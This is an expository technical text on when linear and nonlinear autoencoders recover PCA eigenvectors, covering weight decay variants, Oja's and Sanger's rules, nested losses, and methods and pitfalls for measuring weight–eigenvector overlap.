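In the example, a tied decoder with columns (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0) reaches the minimum error of 0.25. Each column overlaps each of the top two eigenvectors by 0.71, and the two hidden values have a correlation of 0.6. Tying the weights is harmless in itself because, as Conde Mendes and colleagues note for one hidden unit, the optimal map is symmetric, so a tied network can represent it. With weight decay, tied and untied networks have the same solutions.

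### Penalizing the map instead of the layers

Kunin and colleagues also studied a penalty on the overall map, α‖W2W1‖². This penalty arises in denoising, where a network must reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted one. If the corruption adds independent noise of variance s² to every coordinate, the expected error increases by s²‖W2W1‖².

This penalty multiplies each kept direction by λᵢ/(λᵢ + α). In the example, with α = 0.5, the factors are 0.89 and 0.67. Because they differ, the singular vectors of W2W1 are the eigenvectors. But the penalty depends only on the product, so the decoder can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units without changing the loss, and the weights of either layer alone may not match the eigenvectors.

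| Penalty | Mixing of hidden units still allowed | Singular vectors of W2W1 | Singular vectors of W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | any invertible one | any basis of the principal subspace | any basis of the principal subspace |
| on the map | any invertible one | eigenvectors | any basis of the principal subspace |
| on each layer | rotations and reflections | eigenvectors | eigenvectors |

The first experiment used 20 data points with 20 coordinates each. The data matrix had random singular vectors and singular values 1, 2, …, 20. The networks had ten hidden units and a penalty strength of 10. The error was summed over the points, not averaged, so the penalty strength has to be compared with the squared singular values, which run from 121 to 400 for the ten leading directions. The singular vectors of W2W1 matched those of the data under both penalties but not without a penalty. Only the penalty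 on each layer made the encoder and the transposed decoder converge to each other. The eigenvalues of W2W1 also followed the predicted curve for many penalty strengths.

They then trained networks with nine hidden units on the 10,000 MNIST test images. With the penalty on each layer, the decoder's left singular vectors looked like the leading eigenvectors up to sign. With the penalty on the map, they did not, as the theory predicts. That network had still found the eigenvectors, so examining only its decoder would be misleading.

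Training on small batches also produces different updates for networks that compute the same map, even with no penalty. When a network is optimal, the slope of the loss over the full data set is zero for both layers. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (2026) shows that on a random batch the encoder's slope is still exactly zero, but the decoder's is not. The decoder's slope is proportional to the batch's chance correlation between the hidden values and the part of the input outside the principal subspace. Networks with larger encoder weights have larger hidden values, so their decoders receive noisier updates.

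### A different penalty for each hidden unit

Bao and colleagues removed the remaining rotations by giving each hidden unit its own weight decay strength, with α₁ < α₂ < … < αk < λk. At the minimum, column i of the decoder is the eigenvector uᵢ multiplied by √(1 − αᵢ/λᵢ), and only its sign can vary. They also proved that every local minimum is global.

Rotating the hidden units leaves the reconstruction error unchanged but moves weight between units with smaller and larger penalties. The total penalty is lowest when the unit with the smallest penalty has the longest weight vector. In the example, penalty strengths of 0.25 and 0.5 give the decoder columns (0.97, 0, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0), with a total loss of 1.48. Swapping the two eigenvectors between the units gives a saddle point with a loss of 1.63.

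The difference in loss is small, which makes training slow. Lengthening the first unit's weights by 10% in both layers adds 0.155 to the loss, while rotating the two units by 0.1 radians, a change of similar size, adds only 0.002. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the steep direction, so it moves very slowly along the shallow one.

The condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest at the minimum, measures this mismatch. Bao and colleagues showed that it is greater than

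2(k − 1)(λ₁ − λk) · S / (λ₁λk),

where S is the sum of λᵢ − λk over i = 2, …, k − 1. With ten hidden units and leading eigenvalues 10, 9, …, 1, this bound is about 580. With 20 units and eigenvalues 20, 19, …, 1, it is about 6,200.

These figures are for the best possible penalties, and choosing those requires knowing the eigenvalues in advance. Penalties that are best near the minimum can also slow earlier training. A conference reviewer of Bao and colleagues' paper asked how to choose penalties that satisfy the theorem's condition. Another found a mistake in the submitted proof that the encoder is the decoder's transpose, and the published version corrects it.

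Computing PCA with unequal penalties has little advantage over using uniform weight decay followed by a singular value decomposition. Bao and colleagues were more interested in what the slow rotation implies for learning in general, because the training error barely reflects it. One reviewer doubted that a linear autoencoder was the best model for studying this, since the penalties do not resemble common training methods.

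Their remedy is to add a rotation to each gradient step. Let c be the covariance between the values of hidden units 1 and 2. The extra step changes the encoder rows at the rates

dw₁/dt = ½c·w₂ and dw₂/dt = −½c·w₁,

and rotates the decoder to compensate. The output therefore stays the same to first order in the step size, and the error falls as fast as it would without the rotation. The variance of the first unit grows at the rate c², so the rotation stops only when the two units are uncorrelated. With more units, the same rule applies to every pair.

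In the MNIST runs, uniform weight decay never aligned the units with individual eigenvectors, as expected. With momentum, a technique that carries part of each step over into the next, the rotation rule aligned them faster than the penalties did. Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, sped up alignment in the penalized networks.

Bao and colleagues tested networks with 2 to 500 hidden units on synthetic data with 1,000 inputs. They counted the passes through the data that each method needed for the squared overlap between the eigenvectors and their best-matching decoder columns to average 0.7. With many hidden units, the networks with unequal penalties did not reach this average in 50,000 passes, even with Adam, and the rotation rule scaled much better.

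Unequal weight decay can also arise without anyone choosing it. A variational autoencoder adds random noise to its hidden values and penalizes them for differing from a standard distribution. When it is linear and the noise is independent for each unit, its units align with individual eigenvectors in no particular order. Bao and colleagues show that, once the encoder and the noise have adapted to the decoder, the decoder's training step applies weight decay to each unit with a strength that depends on the length of that unit's weight vector.

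### Oja's and Sanger's learning rules

Long before this work on penalties, researchers had found learning rules that reach eigenvectors without a decoder. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, studied a single linear unit with output y = wᵀx. The rule changes its weights by

Δw = η(yx − y²w),

where η is a small step size. The first term is Hebbian and would make the weights grow without limit. The second shrinks them and keeps their length near 1. The average change is proportional to Σw − (wᵀΣw)w, which is zero only if w is zero or a unit eigenvector. Of these, only the top eigenvector is stable.

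Kunin and colleagues describe Oja's rule as gradient descent on an autoencoder with one hidden unit and tied weights. Strictly, the rule follows only the decoder's part of the gradient. The encoder's part is proportional to 1 − ‖w‖², so it vanishes once the weight vector w has length 1.

*Neural networks, principal components, and subspaces* (Oja, 1989) extended the rule to a layer of units. Each unit learns from the part of the input that the whole layer fails to reconstruct. The layer finds the principal subspace but not the individual eigenvectors, because the rule treats all units alike.

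The rule in Sanger (1989), *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, puts the units in order. Unit i subtracts only its own reconstruction and those of the units before it:

Δwᵢ = ηyᵢ(x − y₁w₁ − … − yᵢwᵢ).

The first unit follows Oja's original rule, and the second learns from the part of the input that the first does not reconstruct. Sanger proved that the units' weights converge with probability one to the leading eigenvectors, in order, if the starting weights are random and the step size decreases suitably.

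The proof works through the units one at a time. Suppose the first i − 1 units have converged to their eigenvectors. The weights of unit i along those eigenvectors then decay to zero. Along an eigenvector with a smaller eigenvalue λⱼ, its weight shrinks relative to its weight along uᵢ in proportion to e^(−(λᵢ − λⱼ)t). The weight a along uᵢ itself follows da/dt = λᵢ(a − a³) and settles at 1 or −1. In the example, the first unit loses its second-eigenvector component at a relative rate of 3, and the second unit loses its third-eigenvector component at a relative rate of 0.75.

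Sanger's rule does not require the covariance matrix. With 4,000 inputs and 16 units, that matrix would have 16 million entries, whereas the two products the rule uses have 64,000 and 256. The rotation rule of Bao and colleagues adds one term to Sanger's rule. Because of this term, the part of the update that orders the units does not affect how fast the error falls, whereas in Sanger's rule it does.

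### Reconstructing from the first few units

Changing the error itself can also order the units. *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders* (Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues, 2020) adds up the reconstruction errors of k partial networks, where the i-th uses only the first i hidden units. With two units, the loss is the error of the first unit alone plus the error of both together.

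In the example, a network whose units match the top two eigenvectors has a cost of 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. The tied network with columns (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0) also has an error of 0.25 when both units are used, but its first unit alone has an error of 2.75, so its cost is 3. Network A has a cost of 16.5.

At the minimum, the units recover the eigenvectors in order. The partial error for the first i units is at least the PCA error for i components, and the ordered eigenvectors reach all k of these bounds at once. Every minimum must therefore reach them all, so the first i units together compute the projection onto the first i eigenvectors. Subtracting the projection for i − 1 units from the projection for i units leaves unit i's contribution, uᵢuᵢᵀ. Its decoder column and encoder row must then both be multiples of uᵢ. Their lengths can vary as long as they multiply to 1.

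Oftadeh and colleagues prove that this cost also has no local minima other than its global ones. Every critical point of the new cost is also a critical point of the ordinary error, but the unaligned minima of the ordinary error are not minima of the new cost. The new cost takes little more work to compute than the ordinary error, because the k partial errors combine into a single formula.

In the synthetic experiment, no decoder column matched an eigenvector after training on the ordinary error, but training on the new cost eventually recovered all the eigenvectors in order. The last few took much longer because their eigenvalues were close together. On MNIST with 100 hidden units, the first ten decoder columns gave far better reconstructions under the new cost.

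Nested dropout, which Rippel, Gelbart and Adams proposed in 2014, is a random version of the same idea. At each training step it picks a number b and switches off all the hidden units after the b-th. Bao and colleagues analyzed its average loss. The sum of partial errors is the special case where every b is equally likely. This loss has the same weakness as unequal penalties, with a condition number greater than 8λ₁(k − 1)²/(λ₁ − λk). For the two sets of eigenvalues above, this bound is 720 with 10 units and about 3,000 with 20.

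If the decoder's columns must also be perpendicular unit vectors, their lengths are fixed, and nested dropout recovers the eigenvectors uniquely. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) starts from this linear result and applies the same ordering to sparse autoencoders, which have many hidden units but let only a few be active at a time. Exact recovery of the eigenvectors, however, holds only in the linear case. According to *PCAE* (2026), neither unequal penalties nor these modified errors extend to nonlinear autoencoders, where the remaining variance is entangled with the network's learned representation.

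## How to measure whether weights match eigenvectors

The eigenvectors may appear in a linear autoencoder's units, in its singular vectors, or only in the subspace that its weights span, depending on how it was trained. Someone measuring a trained network often doesn't know which to expect. The score depends on which matrix they decompose, how they compute the covariance, and whether they compare subspaces or single vectors.

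### Which matrix, and which covariance

One optimal network for the running example has encoder rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and decoder columns (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The table, called an overlap matrix, gives the overlap of the network's weight vectors and singular vectors with the three eigenvectors.

| Direction | First eigenvector | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder row 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
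| Encoder row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Decoder column 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoder column 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Encoder, top right singular vector | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Encoder, second right singular vector | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Decoder, top left singular vector | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Decoder, second left singular vector | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0 |

The top singular vector of the decoder is close to the first eigenvector, while the top singular vector of the encoder is closer to the second. The product W2W1 is the projection onto the principal subspace, so any perpendicular pair in that plane is a valid set of singular vectors for it. Software will probably return the coordinate axes, which would look like a perfect match with the eigenvectors.

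In layers with many units, researchers often compare the covariance of the weights with the covariance of the data. The average of wwᵀ over the encoder's rows is W1ᵀW1/k, and its eigenvectors are the encoder's right singular vectors, so this is the same as comparing those singular vectors with the data's eigenvectors, unless one subtracts the mean weight vector first. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, treat each neuron's weights as a random sample and the eigenvectors of the weight covariance as the learned features. They found that, beyond the first layer, two networks trained from different starting weights have activations that differ by a rotation, and that the next layer's weights rotate with them. Anyone who pools deeper weights from several networks must therefore undo the rotation first.

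The covariance should be computed from the inputs to the layer being measured, and it should be centred if the network has bias terms. In the earlier example, where the data have mean (0, 0, 3), the two leading eigenvectors of the uncentred matrix are the third and first axes. Measured against them, a network with biases that spans the principal subspace perfectly would appear to match in only one of two dimensions. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, a study of language models, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) subtract the mean activation before computing eigenvectors.

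### Principal angles

A claim about a subspace needs a measure that doesn't depend on the basis chosen for it, such as the principal angles between two subspaces. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) defines the cosines of these angles as the singular values of V̂ᵀV, where the columns of V and the columns of V̂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions that are perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspaces.

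The rows of the encoder in the table span the same plane as the perpendicular unit vectors (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). The products of these vectors with the top two eigenvectors form the matrix with rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), whose singular values are both 1. Both principal angles are therefore zero, so the encoder spans exactly the principal subspace, although its first row overlaps each eigenvector by only 0.71. Scaling the original rows to length 1 without making them perpendicular gives singular values of 1.31 and 0.54, and 1.31 cannot be a cosine.

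There are several ways to summarize the angles. The average of the squared cosines is the fraction of squared length that the two subspaces share. The distance in *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) is the square root of the difference between k and the sum of the squared cosines. Some theorems bound the largest angle instead. These summaries can differ greatly. For example, if two 16-dimensional subspaces have 15 directions in common and the last pair is perpendicular, they share 94% of their squared length, but their largest principal angle is 90°.

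### The largest overlap with any eigenvector

To test whether a right singular vector of a weight matrix matches any eigenvector of the activation covariance, Staats and colleagues compute its overlap with every eigenvector and keep the largest. Their printed formula omits the absolute value, which is needed because the signs of singular vectors and eigenvectors are arbitrary. Without it, a singular vector pointing exactly opposite to an eigenvector would score zero.

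In the running example, both singular vectors of the encoder score 0.85. The measure ignores order, so the scores don't show that the top singular vector overlaps most with the second eigenvector. Ignoring order is useful when two eigenvalues are close, because sampling errors can swap their eigenvectors, and comparing first with first and second with second would then fail. But several weight vectors can also get their scores from the same eigenvector. If the encoder rows are (1, 10, 0) and (0, 1, 0), their largest overlaps are 0.995 and 1, both with the second eigenvector. These scores don't show that the first eigenvector has no match, which is visible in the full overlap matrix.

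### Chance levels

A random unit vector in d dimensions has an average squared component of 1/d along any fixed direction. A unit vector in a random k-dimensional subspace therefore has, on average, k/d of its squared length in a fixed k-dimensional subspace. This average is 0.02 for 16 dimensions out of 784, and random subspaces rarely differ from it by more than 0.005. It is 0.5 for 384 dimensions out of 768. In the running example it is 2/3, which is higher than the network's score of 1/2 at the saddle where it keeps the first and third eigenvectors.

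The largest of many overlaps is higher than a typical one. In high dimensions, the components of a random unit vector behave like independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d. The largest of d such numbers in absolute value is about

√(2 ln(2d)/d).

The formula gives 0.14 for the 768 dimensions of the language model BERT and 0.07 for the 4,096 of Llama-8B. It slightly overestimates the average, which is nearer 0.12 for d = 768. *Eigenvector Delocalization for Non-Hermitian Random Matrices and Applications* (2018) proves a bound proportional to √(log d/d), and *Eigenvectors of random matrices* (2016) surveys proofs that the eigenvectors of many random matrices obey the same bound. The best score among 768 singular vectors will be a little under 0.2 by chance. Staats and colleagues call an overlap above 0.5 substantial in 768 dimensions, which is far above any of these levels.

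All of these chance levels assume that an untrained direction is equally likely to point anywhere, which makes it too easy to conclude that the weights match the eigenvectors. For any single example, the gradient for a unit's incoming weights is a multiple of the input, so training changes the weights only by adding multiples of inputs. A random combination of centred inputs leans toward the leading eigenvectors, since its expected squared component along each one is proportional to the eigenvalue. In the running example, 76% of this combination's expected squared length lies along the first eigenvector, compared with 33% for a uniformly random direction. An overlap above the uniform chance level may therefore show only that training added inputs to the weights.

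A different baseline applies when one compares the same network at two moments in training. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (2026) studies the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the learning rate is small, the weights barely move between the two moments, so the overlap is close to 1 even if the subspace has not settled. The paper therefore also measures how sensitive the subspace is to perturbation, and treats it as stable only if both measures agree.

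### The misalignment score

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) defines a single score for how well the covariance of the weights, Σw, matches the eigenvectors of the data covariance, Σ. Σw is aligned with Σ if every eigenspace of Σ lies inside an eigenspace of Σw. When each matrix has distinct eigenvalues, this means they have the same eigenvectors. The score is the distance from Σw to the nearest matrix that is aligned with Σ.

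Their distance reflects how hard it is to tell two covariance matrices apart from samples. It is the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one in each direction, between zero-mean Gaussians with those covariances, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the eigenvalues of Σ are distinct, the minimum works out to

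M = Σᵢ √(uᵢᵀΣw uᵢ · uᵢᵀΣw⁻¹uᵢ) − d,

where the sum runs over the eigenvectors uᵢ of Σ.

Suppose that the data eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes and the weight covariance Σw has eigenvalues 4 and 1 along directions turned by 45°. Each term of the sum is √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25, so the score is 0.5. If the eigenvalues of Σw are 1.1 and 1 instead, the directions are still 45° off, but the score drops to 0.002. The score is designed to drop in this case because estimating the directions would take a great many samples. A sum of angles would be equally large in both cases.

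The formula requires Σw to be invertible, so it does not apply directly to an autoencoder with fewer hidden units than inputs. In the running example, there are only two encoder rows in three dimensions, so Σw has no inverse. If we compute the score within the principal subspace, the encoder with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) scores 2√2 − 2 = 0.83, while one with rows along the eigenvectors scores zero. The score suits layers with many more units than inputs, such as image-network layers with small filters.

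A score of zero does not show that the weights have learned anything. Fresh random weights also score near zero, because their covariance is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which is aligned with every covariance matrix. Maennel and colleagues therefore also compute the score against a random set of perpendicular directions. A network that has learned the data's eigenvectors should score low against the data and high against the random directions.

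The score also doesn't show which eigenvectors the weights are largest along. A layer can score zero even when its weights are largest along the direction in which the data varies least. To show this, Maennel and colleagues plot the standard deviation of the weights along each data eigenvector against the standard deviation of the data along it.

The score is also discontinuous in Σ. With Σw = diag(1, 2), it is zero for Σ = diag(1, 1.0001) but 0.12 for Σ = diag(1, 1), whose only eigenspace is the whole plane. Maennel and colleagues prove that no score can be continuous in both matrices and still be zero exactly when the matrices are aligned.

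### Close eigenvalues

Even a perfect measure is limited by how well the eigenvectors themselves are known. The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 bounds how far an error in a matrix can turn its eigenvectors. In the version by Yu and colleagues, if Σ̂ is an estimate of Σ, the angle θ between the estimated and the true j-th eigenvector satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / (eigengap).

Here ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the largest factor by which the error matrix stretches any vector, and the eigengap is the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue. The original theorem is harder to apply because its denominator mixes true and estimated eigenvalues.

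In the running example, an error of 0.1 can turn the first eigenvector by at most 3.8° and the second by at most 15.5°. The bound is often about twice the true angle. Adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries turns the eigenvectors of diag(4, 1) by 1.9° and those of diag(4, 3.9) by 32°. Yu and colleagues give a case in which the error is just over half the eigenvalue gap, yet the estimated top eigenvector is perpendicular to the true one.

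Subspaces are more robust than individual eigenvectors because only the gap between the last eigenvalue included and the first excluded matters. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives a bound on the largest principal angle with this gap, λk − λk+1, in the denominator. For diag(4, 3.9, 0.25) and an error of 0.1, the bound on the angle of the top plane is 3.1°, while the bound on the individual eigenvectors in that plane is too loose to rule out any angle.

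Like the eigenvectors of the data covariance, the singular vectors of the weights are sensitive to small errors when the gaps between their values are small. Yu and colleagues prove a similar bound for singular vectors, with the gap between squared singular values in the denominator. Very weak weight decay leaves that gap small. In the running example with decay of strength 0.01, an error of 0.001 in two of the decoder's entries is enough to turn its singular vectors by 14°, so a poor match may only mean that training hasn't finished.

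### Too few samples

Maennel and colleagues give a formula for sampling error. For two eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂ and n independent Gaussian samples, the estimated angle of the eigenvectors has a variance of about

λ₁λ₂ / (n(λ₁ − λ₂)²).

Estimating an eigenvector's angle with a standard deviation of 2° takes about 365 samples when the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and about 1.3 million when they are 4 and 3.9.

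The effect was checked on real data by computing eigenvectors twice from separate samples. For 5 × 5 patches of images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, each half of the data supplied 27 million patches. The first eigenvectors of the two halves overlapped by 0.9999996, and no overlap was below 0.975. A second comparison used the eigenvectors of first-layer weights from two groups of 30 trained networks, with only 1,920 filters per group. The overlap between the groups was 0.974 for the first eigenvector and 0.598 for the eleventh. The fifth and sixth eigenvectors, which had close eigenvalues of 0.107 and 0.104, overlapped by 0.86 each, mostly because the pair had rotated within a plane that the two groups nearly shared.

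A split-half test like this also indicates the highest overlap to expect when comparing the weights with the data. If two independent estimates of a direction overlap by r, each overlaps the true direction by roughly √r. Even if the eleventh weight eigenvector truly equalled a data eigenvector, the measured overlap would be only about 0.77.

When the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of samples, an eigenvector can become impossible to estimate at all. Suppose that the data have variance ℓ along one direction and variance 1 along all the others. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché found a sharp threshold for the largest sample eigenvalue in 2005, and Paul worked out the consequences for eigenvectors in 2007. With n samples in d dimensions, both large, the leading sample eigenvector has a positive overlap with the true direction only if

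n > d/(ℓ − 1)².

Below the threshold, the overlap tends to zero, and the sample eigenvector is no more informative than a random direction. Above it, the squared overlap tends to (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)), where γ = d/n. For 768 dimensions and ℓ = 2, the threshold is 768 samples. The overlap is 0.71 with 2,304 samples and 0.90 with 7,680. Overlapping image patches and neighbouring words in a text are not independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of patches or words.

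### Eigenvectors that look like waves

Some eigenvectors are easy to estimate but carry little information about the data. Suppose the input coordinates are positions in space or time, and the covariance between positions i and j depends only on their distance, c(i − j). On a ring of positions, waves are then eigenvectors whatever the function c is:

Σⱼ c(i − j) cos(ωj) = λ(ω) cos(ωi), where λ(ω) = Σₘ c(m) cos(ωm).

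For eight positions on a ring, each with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with each of its two neighbours, a wave of frequency ω has eigenvalue λ(ω) = 1 + cos ω. The eigenvalue is 2 for a constant pattern, 1.71 for a wave that completes one cycle around the ring, and 0 for one that alternates in sign at every position. In smooth data of any kind, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues.

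Shinn showed that smooth signals, or copies of one signal shifted in time, give oscillating principal components even when nothing in the data oscillates, and called these "phantom oscillations" (discussed in Dyer and Kording, 2023, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*). *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) explains the effect of shifts. If every neuron follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t), the data have one principal component. If each neuron responds slightly early or late by a time τ, its signal is approximately z(t) − τz′(t) + ½τ²z″(t), and extra components appear that resemble the derivatives of z. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a primer on brain recordings, warns that such components can look like a rotation when plotted against each other.

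The same thing happens when researchers apply PCA to the path that a network's weights take during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a long random walk in many dimensions, projected onto its principal components, traces Lissajous curves, the looping figures made by combining two waves. Interpreting turning points in such a plot therefore requires independent evidence. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) interprets the turning points in its plots only because the loss on unfamiliar inputs changed at the same time.

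According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), each component in phantom oscillations has its own frequency, and lower frequencies account for more variance. The paper describes a network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. The first two components of the network's learned representation show a split between even and odd proton numbers. Smoothness cannot explain this split, because a pattern that alternates at every step would then appear in the last components.

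Images are smooth, and Dyer and Kording note that their principal components are close to Fourier waves. Filters that match the leading eigenvectors of image patches are therefore low-frequency waves, and they would match the leading eigenvectors of patches from almost any other photographs nearly as well. Any smooth weight vector will also overlap strongly with the first few eigenvectors, far more than a random direction would. A fairer baseline than random directions is a set of random weight vectors as smooth as the trained ones, or eigenvectors from unrelated data with the same smoothness.

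## Why a nonlinear hidden layer often still reproduces PCA

The proofs so far cover networks whose hidden units compute only weighted sums. Nonlinear units can compute functions that PCA cannot, but they don't compress better than PCA if the decoder is linear. Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, concluded that for this task "the nonlinearities of the hidden units are useless", and proposed computing the weights with an SVD instead of training.

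### A limit that the encoder cannot change

Let h(x) be the k hidden values, computed from x by any function. The reconstruction, W2h(x) + b, lies in a flat k-dimensional set, the span of the decoder's columns shifted by b. The closest point to x in that set is the projection of x onto it, so the error is at least the average squared distance from the data to the set.

The average squared distance from the data to the set is the variance of the data perpendicular to the set plus the squared distance from the mean of the data to the set. The second term is zero if the set passes through the mean. The first is smallest if the set is parallel to the principal subspace, by the same argument as for linear networks, and it then equals the PCA error. This argument does not depend on the encoder, so a more powerful encoder cannot lower the limit.

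To reach the limit exactly, the network has to be linear on the data. Suppose that λk > λk+1, and let t(x) be the principal component scores, the coordinates of the mean-centred input along the k leading eigenvectors. A network with the PCA error must output the projection μ + Uk t(x) for every example. Its decoder then has the form W2 = UkC with C invertible, and solving for the hidden values gives

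h(x) = C⁻¹t(x) + a constant.

So the hidden values are a linear function of the scores, up to a constant, and the hidden units can be mixed in the same ways as in a linear network.

A hidden unit only needs to be linear at the data points. In the running example's eight points, the first input is always 2 or −2. A unit that depends only on this input and gives different outputs for 2 and −2 is therefore a linear function of it on these points. Two such units, one for each of the first two inputs, reach the minimum error of 0.25 with any strictly increasing activation function.

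The limit also says something about networks that only come close to it. Suppose a network's error exceeds the PCA error by ε. The squared sines of the principal angles between the decoder's subspace and the principal subspace then add up to at most

ε / (λk − λk+1).

In the running example the eigengap is 0.75, so a network with an error of 0.257 has a decoder subspace within 5.5° of the principal one, whatever its encoder. If the eigengap is known, a low error is therefore enough to show that the decoder subspace is close to the principal one, but not to determine the decoder's individual columns.

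### When the limit applies

*On the Regularization of Autoencoders* (Steck and Garcia Garcia, 2021) proves the result for encoders of any depth. The proof treats the hidden values of each training example as free parameters. No encoder can fit the data better than the best free choice of these values, which the SVD gives. A linear encoder can produce exactly those values, so a linear autoencoder fits the data at least as well as one with a deep encoder.

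The width of the last hidden layer sets the limit on accuracy. A network with layers of 784, 2, 100 and 784 units, where the 100 units are nonlinear, is limited only by the error of PCA with 100 components, even though it reduces every image to two numbers. Steck and Garcia Garcia point out that a deep network may therefore find a shorter code in an earlier layer with little loss of accuracy.

The decoder has to be linear because a nonlinear one can achieve a lower error than PCA. For example, points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have variance 0.5 in every direction, so an autoencoder with one hidden unit and a linear decoder has an error of at least 0.5. If the hidden unit stores the angle, a nonlinear decoder can turn it back into the point on the circle, with zero error. *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (2024) similarly reports that on sparse data, in which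 most inputs are zero, a two-layer autoencoder with a linear decoder did no better than it would on Gaussian data. Adding a nonlinearity at the output lowered the error.

The error must also be squared error, with equal weight on every coordinate. The proof still holds if some examples get more weight, since this is equivalent to repeating them. Weighting individual entries of the data matrix, as some recommender systems do, invalidates the proof because the SVD no longer gives the best approximation.

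Researchers disagree about whether nonlinear hidden units can improve on a linear map when the targets differ from the inputs. Roweis and Brody (1999), in *Linear Heteroencoders*, derived the best linear map of limited rank from inputs to separate targets, and stated that nonlinear units before the bottleneck would not improve on it. Steck and Garcia Garcia correctly argue that the linear result does not carry over to nonlinear units. For example, if the input x is symmetric around zero and the target is x², the two are uncorrelated, so the best linear prediction is a constant, while a single hidden unit that computes x² predicts the target perfectly.

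Steck and Garcia Garcia's theorem compares training errors. The argument above applies to any set of examples, including a test set, but the limit for a test set is the error of PCA fitted to the test set itself. PCA fitted to the training set usually does worse than that on new examples, so a nonlinear network could in principle have a lower test error. Steck and Garcia Garcia suggest that the limit may still explain why simple linear models compete with deep autoencoders in recommender systems. In the solvable model of Conde Mendes and colleagues, the linear autoencoder had lower training and test errors than the nonlinear ones.

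### Shrinking into the linear regime

Most activation functions are not linear on most data, so a network that uses them can usually approach the PCA error but not reach it. It gets close when its hidden units stay on a small, nearly straight part of the curve. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), for example, is close to ½ + z/4 when z is near 0. Tiny encoder weights keep z in that range, so the hidden values are almost linear in the input. Large decoder weights then scale them back up, and the output bias removes the constant.

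For one activation function, the cost of leaving the linear regime has an exact formula. Let g(z) = erf(z/√2), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the data are Gaussian and a hidden unit reads only one principal component y, with variance λ. Its pre-activation, the weighted sum before the activation function, is z = wy, with variance s² = λw². The decoder reconstructs y as v·g(z). With the best v, the fraction of the variance of y that the unit recovers is the squared correlation between z and g(z):

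(E[z g(z)])² / (s² E[g(z)²]).

The numerator is easy to compute because, for a Gaussian z, E[z g(z)] = s² E[g′(z)]. The slope g′(z) is √(2/π)·e^(−z²/2), and its average is √(2/π)/√(1 + s²).

For the denominator, note that g(z) is the average of sign(z + n) over a standard Gaussian noise variable n. So E[g(z)²] is the average of sign(z + n₁)·sign(z + n₂) for two independent noise variables. The correlation between z + n₁ and z + n₂ is u = s²/(1 + s²), and the average product of the signs of two Gaussian variables with correlation u is (2/π)arcsin(u). *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) lists the general form of this integral. Substituting both results leaves

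fraction recovered = u / arcsin(u).

For small s the missing fraction is about s⁴/6, so halving the encoder's weights cuts it by a factor of 16. The table gives the formula's values for Gaussian data with the covariance of the running example, using one unit for each of the first two inputs and the same s² for both.

| Pre-activation variance s² | Fraction recovered | Total error | Encoder weight, first unit | Decoder weight, first unit |
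|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.64 | 2.07 | very large | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.955 | 0.475 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.257 | 0.16 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.99998 | 0.2501 | 0.05 | 25 |

With a very large s², the unit outputs only the sign of its component, which still recovers 64% of the variance. At the other extreme, no finite weights reach 0.25, because the best network exists only as a limit in which the encoder's weights go to zero and the decoder's go to infinity. The weights therefore never settle during training.

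### ReLU units

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. Scaling z down doesn't make the unit closer to linear, because the output shrinks by the same factor. A ReLU can still be exactly linear on the data in two ways.

One way to make a hidden unit act linearly is to add a bias large enough to keep it active. In the eight-point example, a unit with encoder weight 1 on the first input and a bias of 2 outputs x₁ + 2, which is 0 or 4, and an output bias removes the constant. For Gaussian data, a bias of three standard deviations of the unit's weighted input leaves the unit inactive on only 0.13% of inputs.

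The other way is to use two units with opposite weights, since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z for every z. This needs no bias, but it takes two units per component, so k units reproduce PCA with only k/2 components.

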